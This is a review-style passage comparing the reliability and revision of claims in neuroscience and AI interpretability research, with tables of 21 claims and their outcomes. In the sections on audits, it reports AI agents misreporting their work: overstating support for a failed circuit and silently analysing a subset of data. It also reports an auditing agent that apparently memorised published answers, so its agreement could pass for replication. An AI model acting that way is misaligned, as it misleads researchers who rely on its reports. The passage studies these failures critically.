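Researchers may reach different conclusions from the same data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. 84% of teams reported a significant result for one hypothesis, about 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for each of the remaining five. On average across the hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of half. The study did not establish which teams were right.

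### Recent tests in many laboratories

More recent projects have tried to remove such differences between laboratories. In the International Brain Laboratory's study of reproducibility, ten laboratories trained mice on the same decision task with the same equipment and aimed electrodes at the same place in the brain. Across 121 recordings, some results still varied a lot between laboratories, partly because electrodes missed their target and partly because tests on single neurons had low statistical power. Stricter quality checks made the results more consistent.

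The Cogitate Consortium's 2025 study came closer to testing mechanisms. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted, and independent laboratories tested the predictions on 256 people with three methods of measuring brain activity. Each theory failed some of its tests. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex that integrated information theory had predicted. They also mostly did not find the burst of activity in the frontal lobes that global workspace theory had predicted when an image disappeared. But a study of two theories cannot give a revision rate for a whole field, especially since the organisers chose them for being prominent.

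### How interpretability papers word their claims

The largest count for interpretability compares the wording of claims with the methods used to support them. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the method and the wording of each separately on Pearl's ladder of causation, which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Probing counted as association and activation patching as intervention, while words such as "encodes", "computes" or "*the* circuit" counted as counterfactual claims. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. In 23 of those, the wording was two rungs higher, typically because a paper had used a probe and written that the model "encodes" something.

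A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, coded the claims, with some human checks. Seven language models then repeated the coding with fixed instructions, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5's share was 42% this time. The scheme ignores hedging, so the claim that a model "may encode" tense scores the same as the claim that it does. When Joshi and colleagues excluded claims whose gap came only from conventional wording, such as the word "the", the share fell to 47%.

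They warn against reading any of these figures as an error rate. One of their examples is an explanation of a learned algorithm that was worded more strongly than its method justified, although several groups had replicated the findings. Nobody has applied the same scheme to neuroscience papers, so the count cannot show that interpretability researchers exaggerate more than neuroscientists.

Joshi and colleagues looked for the information needed to calculate an overturn rate. For each claim, they searched citations, forum posts, software reports and the original researchers' later comments, and recorded whether a replication had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. But the paper gives no totals for these outcomes. Its description of the analysis software lists the tables of replication results among the parts the researchers had switched off.

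### Unstated assumptions and code that doesn't run

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state what has to be true for their evidence to single out a mechanism. For example, a patching study might assume that the patch does not work through a dormant route. None of the ten well-known papers they chose had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without saying what else the claim required.

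Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper has. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much the papers disclosed. Lin and Liu say their sample can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A claim can also be true even if nobody has written down its assumptions.

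In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues ran the code of 30 interpretability projects, using an AI agent they built to check each project against a list of requirements. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, and people had written ten. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that didn't follow from the results.

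Some of the failures were serious. In one project about the indirect object task, an agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. In another, an agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full set. A repository written by people lacked the code for two experiments in the paper. But many failures were missing software packages or invalid files, which prevent others from repeating a study but don't make its conclusion false.

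The scoring also pushes the totals up. The agent assessed each project three times, and a requirement counted as failed if it failed in any of the three. Suppose the agent wrongly fails a requirement 5% of the time. With three assessments of six requirements, a flawless project would still get at least one failure in

1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 60%

of cases. The errors in this example are invented, and many real failures were not false alarms. Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects, and the agent found 67 of them.

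Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, came closest to re-examining published claims. They had an AI agent work out what each part of six published circuits does, then compared its answers with the original explanations. Where the two disagreed, the original explanation sometimes seemed to be wrong. One head in Pythia-160m was labelled a "previous token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In a LLaMA model, several heads that supposedly fetch the contents of a box did not do so consistently. Haklay and colleagues do not report how many labels failed, and a label that fails on ordinary text may still be right for the task in the original study.

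*Case Studies* grades 13 interpretability claims by the strength of their evidence. Two are "validated", but only within small artificial models, and one, about induction heads, has the next grade down. Seven are "causally suggestive" and three are "proposed". A low grade means the evidence has gaps, so these numbers do not measure how often claims are overturned.

### Twenty-one claims and their outcomes

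Neither field has a published revision rate, so the best available record is a list of individual cases. The tables below cover claims from earlier sections that have a clear outcome. "Years" is the time from first publication to the result that changed the claim.

| Claim about brains | First evidence | Outcome | Years | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain | Database of fMRI studies | Refuted | Under 1 | Comparing pain with more alternatives |
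| Monkeys need the orbitofrontal cortex to notice that a reward has moved | Removal by suction | Refuted | Decades | Lesions that spare passing fibres |
| Area LIP computes decisions about motion | Recordings from neurons | Narrowed | About 20 | Silencing the area |
| Broca's area produces speech | Damage in two patients | Reinterpreted | 160 | Separating damage to the area from damage to nearby fibres |
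| The insula plans speech movements | Shared damage in 25 patients | Reinterpreted | 8 | Choosing patients by damage instead of symptoms |
| The fusiform face area is selectively involved in seeing faces | fMRI | Held | | Electrical stimulation |
| People need the hippocampus to remember new events | Memory loss after surgery | Held | | More limited damage in other patients |
| Cells in the visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles | Recordings from neurons | Held | | Recordings in other species |

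| Claim about networks | First evidence | Outcome | Years | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT stores the board in a nonlinear form | Probes and interventions | Reinterpreted | 1 | Linear probe with better labels |
| An unsupervised probe finds what a model knows | Accuracy on questions | Non-unique | 1 | Proof, and adding irrelevant words |
| A particular layer stores a particular fact | Causal tracing and editing | Non-unique | 4 | Finding other sufficient sets of layers |
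| A few neurons store a fact | Ablation and editing | Reinterpreted | 3 | Applying the method to grammar |
| Negative name movers make GPT-2 hedge | Path patching | Reinterpreted | 1 | Studying a head on ordinary text |
| GPT-2 removes names that appear twice | Patching and ablation | Narrowed | 2 | Prompts that repeat both names |
| Transformers add with the Clock | Weights and ablation | Narrowed | Under 1 | Changing the architecture |
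| A network combines shuffles by multiplying matrices | Weights and ablation | Reinterpreted | 1 | Examining the inputs to neurons |
| A network combines shuffles by checking cosets | Weights and interventions | Reinterpreted | Under 1 | Compact proof |
| Only one direction controls refusal | Adding and removing it | Non-unique | 1 | Training other directions |
| Induction heads drive most in-context learning | Timing and ablation | Narrowed | 3 | Ablating them while sparing other heads |
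| Induction heads continue repeated text | Weights and ablation | Held | | Replacing activations the explanation says don't matter |
| Certain neurons in image networks detect curves | Images and weights | Held | | Rebuilding them by hand |

Later work changed 11 of the 13 claims about networks (85%) and five of the eight about brains (63%). It refuted two of the eight brain claims (25%) and none of the network claims.

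Neither comparison can be generalized to the fields as a whole, because these are well-known claims that had already been re-examined and were selected to show how inferences succeed or fail. Four of them (the hippocampus, edge-detecting cells, repeated text and curve detectors) were included because they held. Later work changed all 11 of the other network claims and five of the other six brain claims. The totals also depend on how a paper is divided into claims. Two rows come from the original study of the indirect object circuit, and a third row, for the claim that the circuit's main heads matter, would have added a claim that held.

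The median time to revision was one year for the network claims and about 20 years for the brain claims. This doesn't show that interpretability researchers correct themselves faster, because every revised network claim dates from 2021 or later and so could not have lasted more than about five years before its revision. Some network claims that look safe now may still be overturned many years from now.

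### Whether the comparison is fair

Researchers can rerun a network exactly, so observations about networks should recur more reliably than observations about brains, and when later work changes a claim about a network, it will more often change the explanation. In the network table, no claims were refuted and five were reinterpreted, which fits this expectation. The neuroscience replications mostly tested whether an observation recurs at all, so their failure rate would measure something different from a revision rate in interpretability.

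This advantage has limits. Researchers still test only a sample of prompts, so a result on 100 sentences may not hold on the next 100. Outsiders also can't repeat an experiment on a company's private model.

Easier testing also makes a field look less reliable, because researchers re-test more of its claims. Suppose 30% of the claims in each of two fields are wrong. If researchers re-test a random half of the claims in the first field and a random tenth in the second, they will overturn 15 of every 100 claims in the first field and three of every 100 in the second.

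New networks also replace old ones much faster than brains evolve. GPT-2 small will always be available in the same form, but few people have a reason to check most claims about it once newer models exist. Claims about its indirect object circuit are a rare exception. A general claim about "language models" can also become false as new models appear, without anyone having made a mistake. For example, the layers that matter most for factual recall differ between GPT and Qwen models. A claim about the human hippocampus doesn't become outdated in this way, but it has to cover billions of different brains, whereas many interpretability claims cover a single network.

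AI agents could make re-testing much more common. Bai and colleagues' agent took about an hour to assess a project written by people, while human experts often took more than three. But Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent had memorised the published answer to at least one of its six tasks. It could also guess others from superficial cues. An agent that already knows the answer can agree with a paper without testing it, so counting its agreement as a replication would make the field look more reliable than it is.
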